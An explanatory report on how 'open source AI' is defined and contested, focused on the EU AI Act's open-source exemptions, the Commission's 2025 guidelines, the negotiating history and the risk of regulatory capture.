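# Open source AI as a legal category: how its definition is contested and how it can be captured

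## What open source AI means and what a legal exemption does

"Open source AI" refers to AI models that outsiders may download, run, study, change and pass on. Developers took the phrase from open source software, meaning programs such as the Linux kernel whose human-readable code anyone may inspect and alter. The *AI Openness Report July 2026* from OpenUK, a British open technology group, lists the phrase's meaning for AI as unresolved and notes that people in the field now tend to speak of "open-weight" models instead.

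The term matters because governments have begun to tie legal duties to it. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, developers of some open source models are exempt from part of the paperwork required of closed competitors. In the United States, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that American open-weight models would be exempt from the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption that day.

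### The parts of a model

A language model consists of a short program and a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions on enormous amounts of text. A developer who wants to be "open" can publish any of the program, the weights and the training text, and keep the rest private.

Apertus 1.5 is a useful example because its makers published nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Suppose a hospital wants to use one of them to summarise patients' letters.

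| Part | What it is | What the hospital can do with it | In a typical open-weight release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Run the model on its own machines, so that letters never leave the building, and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on its own examples | Yes |
| Architecture and inference code | The layout of the model and the program that runs it | Load the weights and get answers | Yes |
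| Training code | The programs that clean the data and adjust the weights | See what the developers filtered out, and repeat or alter the training | No |
| Training data | The text, images and audio behind the weights | Search for personal records, or check whether the questions in a medical test were in the data already | No |
| Documentation | Technical reports and model cards (short fact sheets) | Learn which languages and tasks the developers tested | In part |
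| Licence | The legal terms | Find out whether it may use the model in paid care and share its version with other hospitals | Yes, on very varied terms |

How useful each part is depends on the user. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that weights alone do nothing, but anyone who also has the architecture can run or fine-tune the model with very little computing power. So the hospital gets most of what it needs from the top two rows. No hospital is going to repeat the original training, which for the first Apertus models meant processing 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) on a supercomputer.

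Training data and code are mainly useful as a source of knowledge for researchers. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study of Olmo, a model from the American nonprofit Ai2, in which researchers added new information to the training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. They needed the full dataset and saved copies of the model from different stages of training, and an ordinary open-weight release includes neither.

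### Four freedoms written for software

AI developers inherited their idea of openness from the free software movement. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* sets out four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute modified versions. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the American nonprofit that maintains the definition of open source software, shortens these to use, study, modify and share. A ban on commercial use violates the first freedom. To change a program and distribute modified versions, people need its source code, which the GNU Project defines as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in".

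For ordinary software, programmers write and modify source code, which a compiler turns into a program a machine can run. A model has no exact equivalent. Its weights resemble a compiled program because nobody wrote them and nobody can read them line by line. But they also resemble source code, because engineers who want to change a model usually start from the weights and train further. In February 2025, the Free Software Foundation concluded in slides for FOSDEM, a developers' conference in Brussels, that the non-software parts of machine learning have no equivalent of source code.

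The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees. He argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) that the training data is the source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed. The OSI rejects this in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. It argues that humans program the Linux kernel and can rebuild it reliably from its source, whereas a model acquires its behaviour in training that even its creators struggle to replicate. *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024), by the European think tank Open Future, takes a middle position. It accepts that data is not literally source code, but argues that "open source" can only apply to AI by analogy and that training data is the closest analogue. The dispute is over which analogy to adopt, so further facts about neural networks will not settle it.

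Whether the definition requires developers to release their training data matters because they often cannot share it. Privacy law protects medical records. A law that permits training on copyrighted text may still forbid distributing that text, and the public domain differs from country to country. The OSI argues that a strict data requirement would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Apertus is evidence that a model can be built within that niche, since Xu and colleagues trained it only on openly available data and published the list. They acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, but they attribute the growing rarity of fully open models to cost and complexity, so the capability gap should not be blamed entirely on data.

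Licences cause a separate problem. White, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, observe that open source licences cover the code for a model's architecture but not its parameters. Whether copyright applies to weights at all is unsettled. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) leans towards no, because copyright requires a human author. A developer who attaches conditions to weights may therefore have to rely on contract, which the GNU Project warns can impose a much larger range of restrictions than copyright can. The same paper identifies a conflict between using an OSI-approved licence and restricting how a model is used, because these licences cannot exclude any field of use. A developer who wants to forbid weapons work, for example, cannot use one.

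### Closed, open-weight and fully open

With a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, users send in text and get text back, and the provider can change the model at any time. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can rerun that part of the experiment.

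An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of what the licence allows or what else the developer withholds. A downloaded copy stays fixed, which Michaelov and colleagues consider enough for measuring what a model does and comparing it with others. For research into why it behaves as it does, weights are only sometimes enough. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, stresses that developers cannot recall weights once they are public, and that users can remove safeguards more easily than with a closed model.

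A fully open model comes with weights, data, code and documentation, under terms that let anyone use them for any purpose. The OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) of October 2024 sets a standard between open-weight and fully open. It accepts a detailed description of the data where the data cannot be shared.

These categories are regions on a scale, and careful people place the same model differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats OpenAI's gpt-oss models as open-weight. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, put them one step lower, among "partially open" models. It is debatable whether even Apertus gives users the freedom to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", as the Open Source Initiative defines it. Its weights carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but users must accept an acceptable-use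 policy before downloading them.

### When a label becomes a legal boundary

As long as "open source" is only a marketing term, a company that stretches it risks some embarrassment and may mislead some customers, but nobody's legal duties change. Once a law exempts open source models, whether a model counts as open source determines its developer's legal duties.

A firm whose model has downloadable weights, secret training data and a licence that shuts out large competitors has three options. It can carry out the ordinary duties at a cost of *D* a year, qualify for the exemption honestly by disclosing its data and loosening its licence at a cost of *Q*, or claim the exemption falsely at an expected cost of *F*, which is the chance of being caught times the penalty. If it cares only about money, it picks the cheapest option and pays min(*D*, *Q*, *F*). If lawmakers widen the definition until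 the model qualifies as it stands, the firm pays nothing. So a campaign that raises the chance of a wider definition by *p* is worth up to *p* × min(*D*, *Q*, *F*) a year. If the duties cost €2 million, qualifying honestly costs €10 million, a false claim costs €5 million and *p* is 25 percentage points, the campaign is worth up to €500,000 a year.

The numbers are invented, and real firms also care about their reputations, but some consequences still follow from the formula. If the legal duties are light, an exemption from them is worth little, however much people argue about the term. Weak checking makes *F* small, so a firm hardly needs to lobby because it can simply claim the label. *Q* can be large even when disclosure takes little work, because firms may fear competition and copyright claims, which Open Future gives as the reasons for growing secrecy about training data.

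Some groups also have a financial interest in a narrow definition. Closed developers that must meet the full legal duties want fewer of their rivals to be exempt, and groups that already publish everything gain if the exemption stays rare.

Whether a wide definition is bad depends on what the exemption is for. If lawmakers excuse open developers from paperwork because outsiders can inspect the model themselves, the exemption should require data, code and documentation, not just weights. If the aim is cheap access and more competition, weights under a permissive licence might be enough. Openness may not justify lighter duties at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records proposals both for special exemptions and for stricter testing before release.

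### Where the boundary can move

People who want to move the boundary of the exemption can try to do so in four places. The most visible is the legal text, where lawmakers decide which words confer the exemption. The second is official interpretation, such as a regulator's guidance on whether a licence that bans commercial use still counts as open source. Guidance can move the boundary without a vote in any legislature. In the American case, Hess reported that the White House had no plans to publish the review framework, so outsiders may see neither the text nor its interpretation.

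The custodian is the body that writes, keeps and revises a definition outside the law, as the Open Source Initiative (OSI) does with its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Lawmakers can borrow its wording, and officials can rely on it when their own is vague. The custodian's influence has limits, since OpenUK concluded that the OSAID did not gain support. But Open Future noted that the OSAID and the AI Act agree on the most disputed point, because neither requires open training data. The definition may also change. In November 2026 *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced that the OSI had held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

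Finally, a strict definition excludes nobody unless someone checks actual models against it. The OSI reviews legal documents but declines to review individual AI systems, and it describes the list of models that passed its early trials as "not certifications of any kind". Open Future thinks a standard for AI will eventually need a compliance process for the systems themselves.

### Capture, openwashing and lobbying

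Capture here means that an industry steers a rule, or the body that maintains it, towards the industry's interest and away from the public's. A rule that suits an industry is not captured if the industry did nothing to bring it about, or if the rule also serves the public.

Openwashing means calling a model open while withholding what the word implies, to gain what *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes as reputational or legal benefit. It doesn't require any rule to change. Open Future's standard example is Meta, which calls its Llama models open source although their licence restricts reuse and the company discloses nothing about the training data.

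Lobbying is the hardest to separate from capture, because the two can look identical from outside. The firm with the restrictive licence is openwashing if it ticks "open source" on a form. It is engaged in ordinary lobbying if it argues in a public consultation that such licences should qualify and officials weigh its argument against others, and it may even be right. The lobbying becomes capture if the firm's pressure gets a clause admitting such licences adopted and that clause defeats the purpose of the exemption.

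Reasonable people disagree about how much openness is enough. Smith and colleagues ran a workshop with participants from several sectors, mostly based in the United States, who were split over whether openness should be compulsory or conditional. The researchers suggest that companies benefit from this disagreement because they can cite some respectable set of values to justify almost any degree of openness.

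Accounts differ on why the OSI's definition does not require developers to release training data. Schneier alleges that the OSI "seems to have been co-opted" by companies that want both secrecy and the label, and he infers this from what the definition permits. The OSI says the decision came from volunteer working groups, which judged training and data-processing code more important than the data for modifying a system. It also cites fields such as medicine, where nobody can lawfully share the data. Open Future calls the choice pragmatic and contentious. It also reports that Meta publicly rejected the finished definition, which counts against the simplest version of Schneier's account, though other companies may have got what they wanted. Deciding between these accounts requires evidence beyond the definition's wording about who pressed for it and what they gained.

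## What the EU AI Act exempts and how the exemption was negotiated

Four articles of the AI Act relieve open source developers of duties, but the Act never defines "open source". Article 3 of the original text, archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, defines dozens of terms, including "deep fake" and "critical infrastructure", but not "open source". When lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they added definitions for two sizes of company but still did not define the term.

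Developers therefore have to look for the meaning in the recitals, the explanations that precede the articles of a European law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital alone cannot create a duty or a right. In the adopted text from the Council of the European Union, recital 102 describes open source models as ones that users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute". The developer may still require credit and comparable terms for later versions, as many software licences do.

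Under Recital 102, a general-purpose model also counts as highly transparent if its weights and information about its architecture and usage are public, even if its training data is not. According to Recital 104, an open release may reveal little about the training data or copyright compliance, so lawmakers kept the duties on both.

### What the four articles waive

| Article | Who benefits | What they can skip | What still applies |
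|---|---|---|---|
| 2(12) | Anyone who releases an AI system (a working application) under a free and open-source licence | The whole Act | Everything relevant, if the system is high-risk, falls under a ban, or comes under the transparency rules of Article 50 |
| 25(4) | Suppliers of open tools, services, processes or components, but not of general-purpose models | A written agreement to give information and technical help to the maker of a high-risk system | Nothing binding; recital 89 encourages model cards |
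| 53(2) | Providers of open general-purpose models | Technical documentation for the authorities, and documentation for companies that build on the model | Copyright policy, public summary of training content, cooperation with the authorities |
| 54(6) | The same providers, if they are based outside the EU | Appointing a representative inside the EU | The same duties as under Article 53(2) |

Providers of systemic-risk models get nothing from Articles 53(2) and 54(6).

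Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exception in Article 2(12) "surprisingly limited", although it looks the most generous. It covers only applications that are not high-risk, banned or subject to Article 50, and the Act puts few duties on those. The main duty it waives is in Article 4, on training staff to understand AI, and that duty became lighter in July 2026. Companies must now take measures to support such training, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

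Article 25(4) makes an exception for people further from the market, such as a volunteer who publishes a speech-recognition library that a manufacturer builds into a high-risk product. The volunteer would otherwise need a contract with the manufacturer setting out what information and help to provide. According to the text in DATUREX's *Recital 89*, lawmakers only encourage the volunteer to follow common documentation practices.

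The clause that matters most to companies is Article 53(2), because it covers the models they compete over. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- (a) to write technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, for the authorities to request;
- (b) to give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
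- (c) to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who have opted out of data mining;
- (d) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on an official template.

An open source provider is exempt from duties (a) and (b). The public loses nothing from the exemption from (a), since only the authorities could have asked for that documentation. The authorities lose a standing file on how the developer trained and tested the model, information that published weights do not contain. Recital 102 reasons that openness already provides the transparency. That reasoning fits (b) better than (a), because a company with the weights can test the model's limits for itself, at some expense.

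The remaining duties are real but not severe. Under recital 107, the training data summary could list the main data collections and describe the other sources in prose. Under recital 108, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, should check that the copyright policy and the summary exist without assessing the training data work by work.

Recital 103 denies the exemption to components that a developer sells or otherwise monetises, for example through paid technical support or a software platform. It also excludes components whose developer uses personal data for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Transactions between microenterprises do not count, and putting a model on an open repository is not monetisation in itself. But Article 53(2) contains no condition about monetisation, so a firm that releases a model under an open licence and sells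 support for it could qualify under the article but not under the recital. The Commission addressed this conflict in its guidelines of July 2025.

### One model from research project to systemic risk

A hypothetical start-up in Lisbon builds the first version of its model, Sardinha, for a scientific study and shares it with two universities. The Act does not apply, whatever the licence, because Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Sardinha also has only 300 million parameters, and under Recital 98 a model trained on large amounts of data should count as general from a billion.

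Sardinha 2 has 8 billion parameters, and the company publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence to attract customers. Although the download is free, Sardinha 2 is now a general-purpose model on the European market, because the Act covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Under the exemption, the company has to write only a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption helps the company most at this stage. If the company were in Zurich, it would not need an EU representative either, and the same applies to Apertus's Swiss developers, provided that their terms qualify.

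The start-up then sells support contracts for Sardinha 2. On a strict reading of recital 103, duties (a) and (b) apply again, even though the weights and licence have not changed.

The company also turns the model into a chatbot and releases all of it under the same licence. The chatbot is an AI system, so Article 2(12) applies, but Article 50 still requires the company to tell people they are talking to a machine and to mark generated content. A version that ranks job applicants would be high-risk and would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

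Sardinha 3 takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Recital 112 stresses early notice for planned open releases, because compliance measures are harder to carry out once the weights are public. The company can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the company owes all four duties despite the Apache licence, and must also test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack.

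The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### What the exemption is worth

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of compliance for an average high-risk system at roughly €6,000 to €7,000, but it predates the rules for general-purpose models. For a rough estimate, suppose an engineer and a lawyer need a combined six months to write the documents for (a) and (b), at €10,000 a month, and two months a year to keep them current. The developer of Sardinha 2 would save €60,000 at the start and €20,000 a year afterwards. A developer outside Europe would also save the representative's fee.

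That saving, the cost of carrying out the ordinary duties, is the *D* in the formula for the value of a lobbying campaign. For one model, a campaign that raises the chance of a favourable definition by 25 percentage points is worth at most €15,000 in the first year and €5,000 in each later year. If the guess at the saving is ten times too low, the campaign is worth at most €50,000 in each later year. The saving on documentation alone gives few firms much reason to fight over the phrase.

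Some of the exemption's value is harder to estimate. A firm with ten models saves ten times as much, and customers may read a legal exemption as an endorsement. Other laws might borrow the wording and attach more benefits to it. A developer may also prefer not to keep a file on its training methods that officials could request, although it must still provide the data summary, which is the most sensitive disclosure.

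The exemption stops at 10^25 operations, where the expensive duties begin. The level of that threshold therefore mattered far more to a large developer of open models than the definition of open source did.

### Fines and dates

The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the same ceiling for most duties concerning AI systems, and €35 million or 7% for banned practices. A start-up with €2 million in turnover that wrongly claims an exemption could therefore, in theory, be fined several times its turnover. Actual fines are likely to be far lower, because the law requires them to be proportionate.

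The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but lawmakers delayed fines on model providers until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the exemption does not yet matter for many older open releases.

Two days before enforcement began, the European Commission published its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Companies that build on a general-purpose model can use the channel to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55. This makes it riskier for a provider to falsely claim that its model is open source, because a company that didn't receive the documents listed in Article 53(1)(b) has both a reason to complain and some of the evidence.

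### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amended much of the Act. It did not change Articles 2(12), 53(2) and 54(6) or the fines for model providers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows Article 2(12) unchanged from 2024. The exemption still changed in practice because other provisions changed.

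The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list in Article 25(4) of things for which a supplier owes a written agreement, which already covered AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The open source exception in the same paragraph still names only tools, services, processes and components. A strict reader could conclude that someone who openly releases a small, specialised model, such as one that reads X-rays, now owes a contract to every manufacturer that uses it. But Recital 103 counts models among "AI components", which would keep them within the exception. That reading will probably prevail, since nothing in the Omnibus suggests that lawmakers meant to take the exception away, but it would be safer to add "AI model" to the exception as well.

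Lawmakers also added Article 25(4) to the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so suppliers covered by the exception now avoid a larger risk. They gain little from the exception until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, because the Omnibus postponed this part of the Act along with the other high-risk rules.

The open source exemption in Article 2(12) has narrowed, although its text has not changed, because the Omnibus added to the list of banned practices, which the exemption has never covered. The new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also applies to systems not built for that purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards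 in place. Openly licensed image generators have to meet the same test. Recital 12 makes one allowance for how a system was released, with open source releases as the example. When users get around the safeguards, the provider's corrective measures need only be reasonable given that method of release.

### Where the negotiators started

EU laws of this kind start as a Commission proposal. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament each adopt a position. Negotiators from all three then meet in "trilogues" to agree on a common text.

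The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its uses and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position extended the law to general-purpose AI systems and explicitly included those placed on the market "as open source software". The adopted Act has a milder version of this wording, under which a model can count as general-purpose "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

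Open source developers did better in Parliament. Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, argued publicly in February 2023 that the Act should exempt them. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 did exempt "AI components provided under free and open-source licences", unless they formed part of a high-risk system or one subject to the bans or transparency rules. But the exemption did not cover "foundation models", Parliament's term for large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks.

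So in the summer of 2023 neither institution was offering open general-purpose models what Article 53(2) now gives them.

Much of the surrounding language is recognisably Parliament's. Recital 103, on monetisation, closely follows Parliament's draft, including the exceptions for microenterprises and for personal data used to improve security. So does recital 89, which frees component developers from duties towards companies further along the chain while encouraging model cards. Parliament also asked for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training material, though its version covered only works under copyright and the final one covers all training content. These passages share whole strings of words with Parliament's draft, which is strong evidence of its influence.

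### July to December 2023

On 26 July 2023, GitHub, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Open Future and two groups that build open models and datasets, EleutherAI and LAION, published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked lawmakers to define AI components clearly and to confirm that collaborating on these components and posting them in public repositories does not by itself trigger the Act's obligations. They also asked for a research exception that allowed limited real-world testing, and for foundation model requirements that took account of how developers build and share the models.

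The signatories got only some of what they asked for. The final Act does not define AI components, and only describes them in recital 103. That recital protects open repositories, but Parliament had already voted for similar wording in June, so the signatories were defending an existing gain. They lost outright on research: under Article 2(8), "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". The best candidate for a real win is Article 53(2), which gives open foundation models lighter duties. The paper asked for something like this before the change was made, but it did not propose the final wording, and by November more powerful people were also pushing for lighter rules.

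During the autumn the negotiators moved towards two tiers of rules, with basic duties for all large models and stricter ones for the most capable. In November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules on foundation models. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, and proposed that developers commit to codes of conduct and publish model cards, with no sanctions at first.

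The Council gave its negotiators a revised mandate on 29 November and 1 December, and the last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December. The Council's presidency reported the results to member states' ambassadors the following month in a note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2024). The three governments did not get what they had asked for, since the Act contains binding duties and fines for model providers. But providers can show compliance through codes of practice drawn up with industry, and fines could not start for a year. Both concessions look like softened versions of proposals in the November paper. The note does not attribute them to anyone, so the link is an inference from the similarity and the timing.

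According to the note, the Council wanted the threshold for systemic risk set at 10^26 operations, Parliament wanted it below 10^25, and they settled on 10^25. Under the Council's threshold, an open model trained with up to ten times as much computing power could have kept its exemption and avoided the costly duties, unless the Commission individually designated it as posing systemic risk.

The note's summary of the main elements of the deal covers the threshold, the copyright duties and the fines, but not the open source exception for models. Perhaps the presidency saw the exception as a minor point, or assumed that the ambassadors already knew of it. The note, which was written to get governments' approval for the deal, does not explain who wanted the exception or why. According to the note, officials spent January 2024 aligning the recitals with the agreed articles, so some of the explanatory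 wording that developers now depend on may date from after the political deal.

### Mistral's part

Mistral, a Paris company founded in spring 2023, had released its first model that September under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products and uses, not the underlying models. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised the company and held shares in it. In November, the French government took much the same position as Mensch.

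These facts show that Mistral had access and that its position matched the government's, but not that it caused the government's position. France could have reached that position on its own because it wanted a national AI champion. Germany, which had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha, backed the same paper. The case that Mistral influenced the government is stronger for France's general resistance to model rules than for open source in particular, because the November proposal would have spared closed models too.

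Mistral's later conduct fits that reading. On 26 February 2024, just over two weeks before Parliament's final vote, it announced a partnership with Microsoft and released Mistral Large, its most capable model to date, without publishing the weights. A company that gives away open models and sells closed ones benefits from an open source exception only for the open models, but it benefits from a high compute threshold for its whole range.

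## How the Commission decides which models qualify

The AI Act does not define "free and open-source licence", so developers have to rely on the interpretation of the European Commission, which could fine them. Section 4 of the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives that interpretation. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations took effect.

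The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines. In practice, its interpretation will decide most cases unless someone challenges it in court.

### Which models the exemption can reach

The exemption only matters for models trained with between about 10^23 and 10^25 operations of compute. Below that range, the Commission does not normally consider a model general-purpose, so the obligations that the exemption lifts would not apply anyway. Above 10^25, the threshold for systemic risk, the exemption is not available.

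Developers can estimate their position with a rule of thumb from the consultation text of April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to learn from it. The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.3 × 10^24, so it is eligible by some margin.

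Because only active parameters count, a model can be much bigger than Apertus and still have a lower estimate of training compute. Kimi K2, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion of them per token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Training on another model's output also adds little to the total. In its online answers to developers, the European Commission says that compute used to generate synthetic training data counts if the data is not public, but compute used to train the model that generated it does not. A developer can therefore copy some of a much larger model's abilities and keep the exemption.

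The Commission raised the lower limit during drafting, from the 10^22 operations it proposed in April to 10^23 in July. It explained that several of the smaller models behind its first figure were research projects by non-commercial developers and did not represent the models the Act should cover. The increase probably helped small open developers more than anything in the exemption itself, because a developer below the limit does not have to produce a copyright policy or a training summary either.

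People who adapt open models also benefited. The April text presumed that anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations to modify a model and then marketed it was a provider with duties of their own. The final threshold is a third of the original model's training compute. A company fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model would now need about 2 × 10^24 operations to reach it, some 600 times the April figure.

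### What the licence must allow

For a model in this range, the Commission looks first at the licence, which must let anyone obtain the model without paying, use it, alter it and pass it on. The developer may verify users for safety reasons if the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also require credit and comparable terms for later versions, as recital 102 allows. If it does not require comparable terms, people must be free to release their versions on any terms, including closed ones.

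Paragraph 77 describes open source licensing as a practice that "makes use of copyright", although it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. That uncertainty could have left a loophole in paragraph 80, which requires the provider to guarantee that it will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use. A developer could give that guarantee and still impose the same restrictions by contract, but the paragraph's next sentence rules out any restriction on use beyond credit and comparable terms.

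Paragraph 83 lists examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
- a usage restriction that begins at a certain number of users;
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

Paragraph 84 allows developers to restrict some uses, which paragraph 80 seems to forbid. The licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but the developer may add "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be reasonable and proportionate, and must be based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. The OSAID requires freedom to use a system for any purpose and makes no such exception.

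The Commission would presumably accept a ban on developing biological weapons, and would reject a ban on use by rival AI companies, whatever safety reason the developer gave. Cases in between are harder. Suppose the Lisbon start-up forbids anyone to train other models on Sardinha 2's output, arguing that the copies would lack its safeguards. The ban applies to everybody and the worry is reasonable, but it also protects the company from competitors. The Commission would have to decide whether the risk is significant and whether a total ban is proportionate, and the guidelines contain no worked example to help.

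### When the developer may charge money

On a strict reading of recital 103, the start-up lost its exemption when it began selling support for Sardinha 2, but the guidelines let it keep the exemption as long as customers can use the model fully without buying anything.

The Commission asks whether people have to pay to access, use, modify or distribute the model. Paragraph 86 treats each of these arrangements as monetisation:

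- a licence that is free for academics but charges for commercial or large-scale use;
- paid support without which the model would not work or be accessible;
- compulsory support, training or maintenance contracts;
- hosting the model only on the provider's own platform, if users must pay or see paid advertisements.

Under paragraph 88, a developer may sell optional services alongside the free model, including "premium versions of the model with advanced features", plug-ins and update systems. So the start-up can release Sardinha 2 for free and sell a more advanced version.

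The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. If the free and premium versions of Sardinha 2 share a pre-training run, they are one model with an open version and a closed one. The company must probably write the usual documentation for the closed version, since Article 53(2) exempts only models whose weights are public. But a company could argue that paragraph 88 lets the exemption cover both.

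Under paragraph 87, requiring people to hand over personal data to get the model also counts as monetisation, unless the developer processes the data strictly for the model's security and without commercial gain. A developer whose download form feeds a marketing list would therefore lose the exemption. The Commission is stricter here than recital 103, which also allows personal data to be used to improve compatibility and interoperability.

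The guidelines keep recital 103's exception for microenterprises, meaning firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover.

### What the developer must publish

A developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and usage, clearly enough for outsiders to use and modify the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. A developer can meet this standard without releasing any training data, training code or test results.

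These requirements overlap heavily with the documentation that closed developers must give to companies building on their models. In a separate set of short answers about the guidelines, the European Commission says this documentation covers intended tasks and acceptable-use policies, technical specifications, integration requirements, and the type, origin and curation of the data used for training, testing and validation. The main thing an open developer can leave out is the information about data.

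The exemption therefore spares developers less documentation than it appears to, and it lets them withhold information that nobody can reliably recover from the weights. Companies that build on the model then lack that information. Orrick warns organisations adopting open source AI that questions about training data may be hard to answer, and suggests that the provider's public summary of training content might help.

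### How the text changed between April and July 2025

The Commission consulted the public on the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and showed a later draft to member states on 30 June. The clause on the right to modify a model hardly changed, but most of the others did.

| Clause | April consultation text | July guidelines | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No payment or other restrictions | Adds that developers may verify users for safety and security | Looser |
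| Use | Conditions may only secure credit and comparable terms | Keeps this rule, then allows safety-oriented restrictions in paragraph 84 | Looser |
| Distribution | Conditions may only secure credit and comparable terms | Conditions "often consist only" in credit; people may release their versions on closed terms | Slightly looser |
| Disqualifying terms | No examples | Four examples | Clearer, and harder on restrictive licences |
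| Paid services | Associated services must be free, and paid support counts as monetisation | Optional support, services and premium versions do not count | Much looser |
| Personal data | May serve security, compatibility or interoperability | May serve security only, without commercial gain | Stricter |
| Public information | Weights and "supporting documentation" in a usable form | Adds minimum contents for the usage information | Stricter |

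The consultation changes narrowed the definition in some respects and widened it in others, so they were not simply the result of industry pushing to widen it. But the largest relaxation, on paid services, was very valuable to companies that earn money around open models.

The best-documented request came from 31 members of the European Parliament, twelve days before the consultation opened. In a letter that the Open Source Initiative published as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), they asked the Commission to rule that models with restrictions like those on Meta's Llama cannot count as open source under the Act. They also complained that the companies behind such models withheld code and information about training data. One signatory, Brando Benifei, had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act.

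They got roughly half of what they wanted. Paragraph 83 disqualifies licences with user-number thresholds, which were their main complaint about Llama, but developers can keep the data secret. They also asked the Commission to monitor efforts to agree on a common definition, citing the OSI's work, but the open source section of the guidelines never mentions the OSI. Their influence on paragraph 83 is plausible but hard to measure. The April text had already limited developers to conditions on credit and comparable terms, so it would also have disqualified a licence like Llama's.

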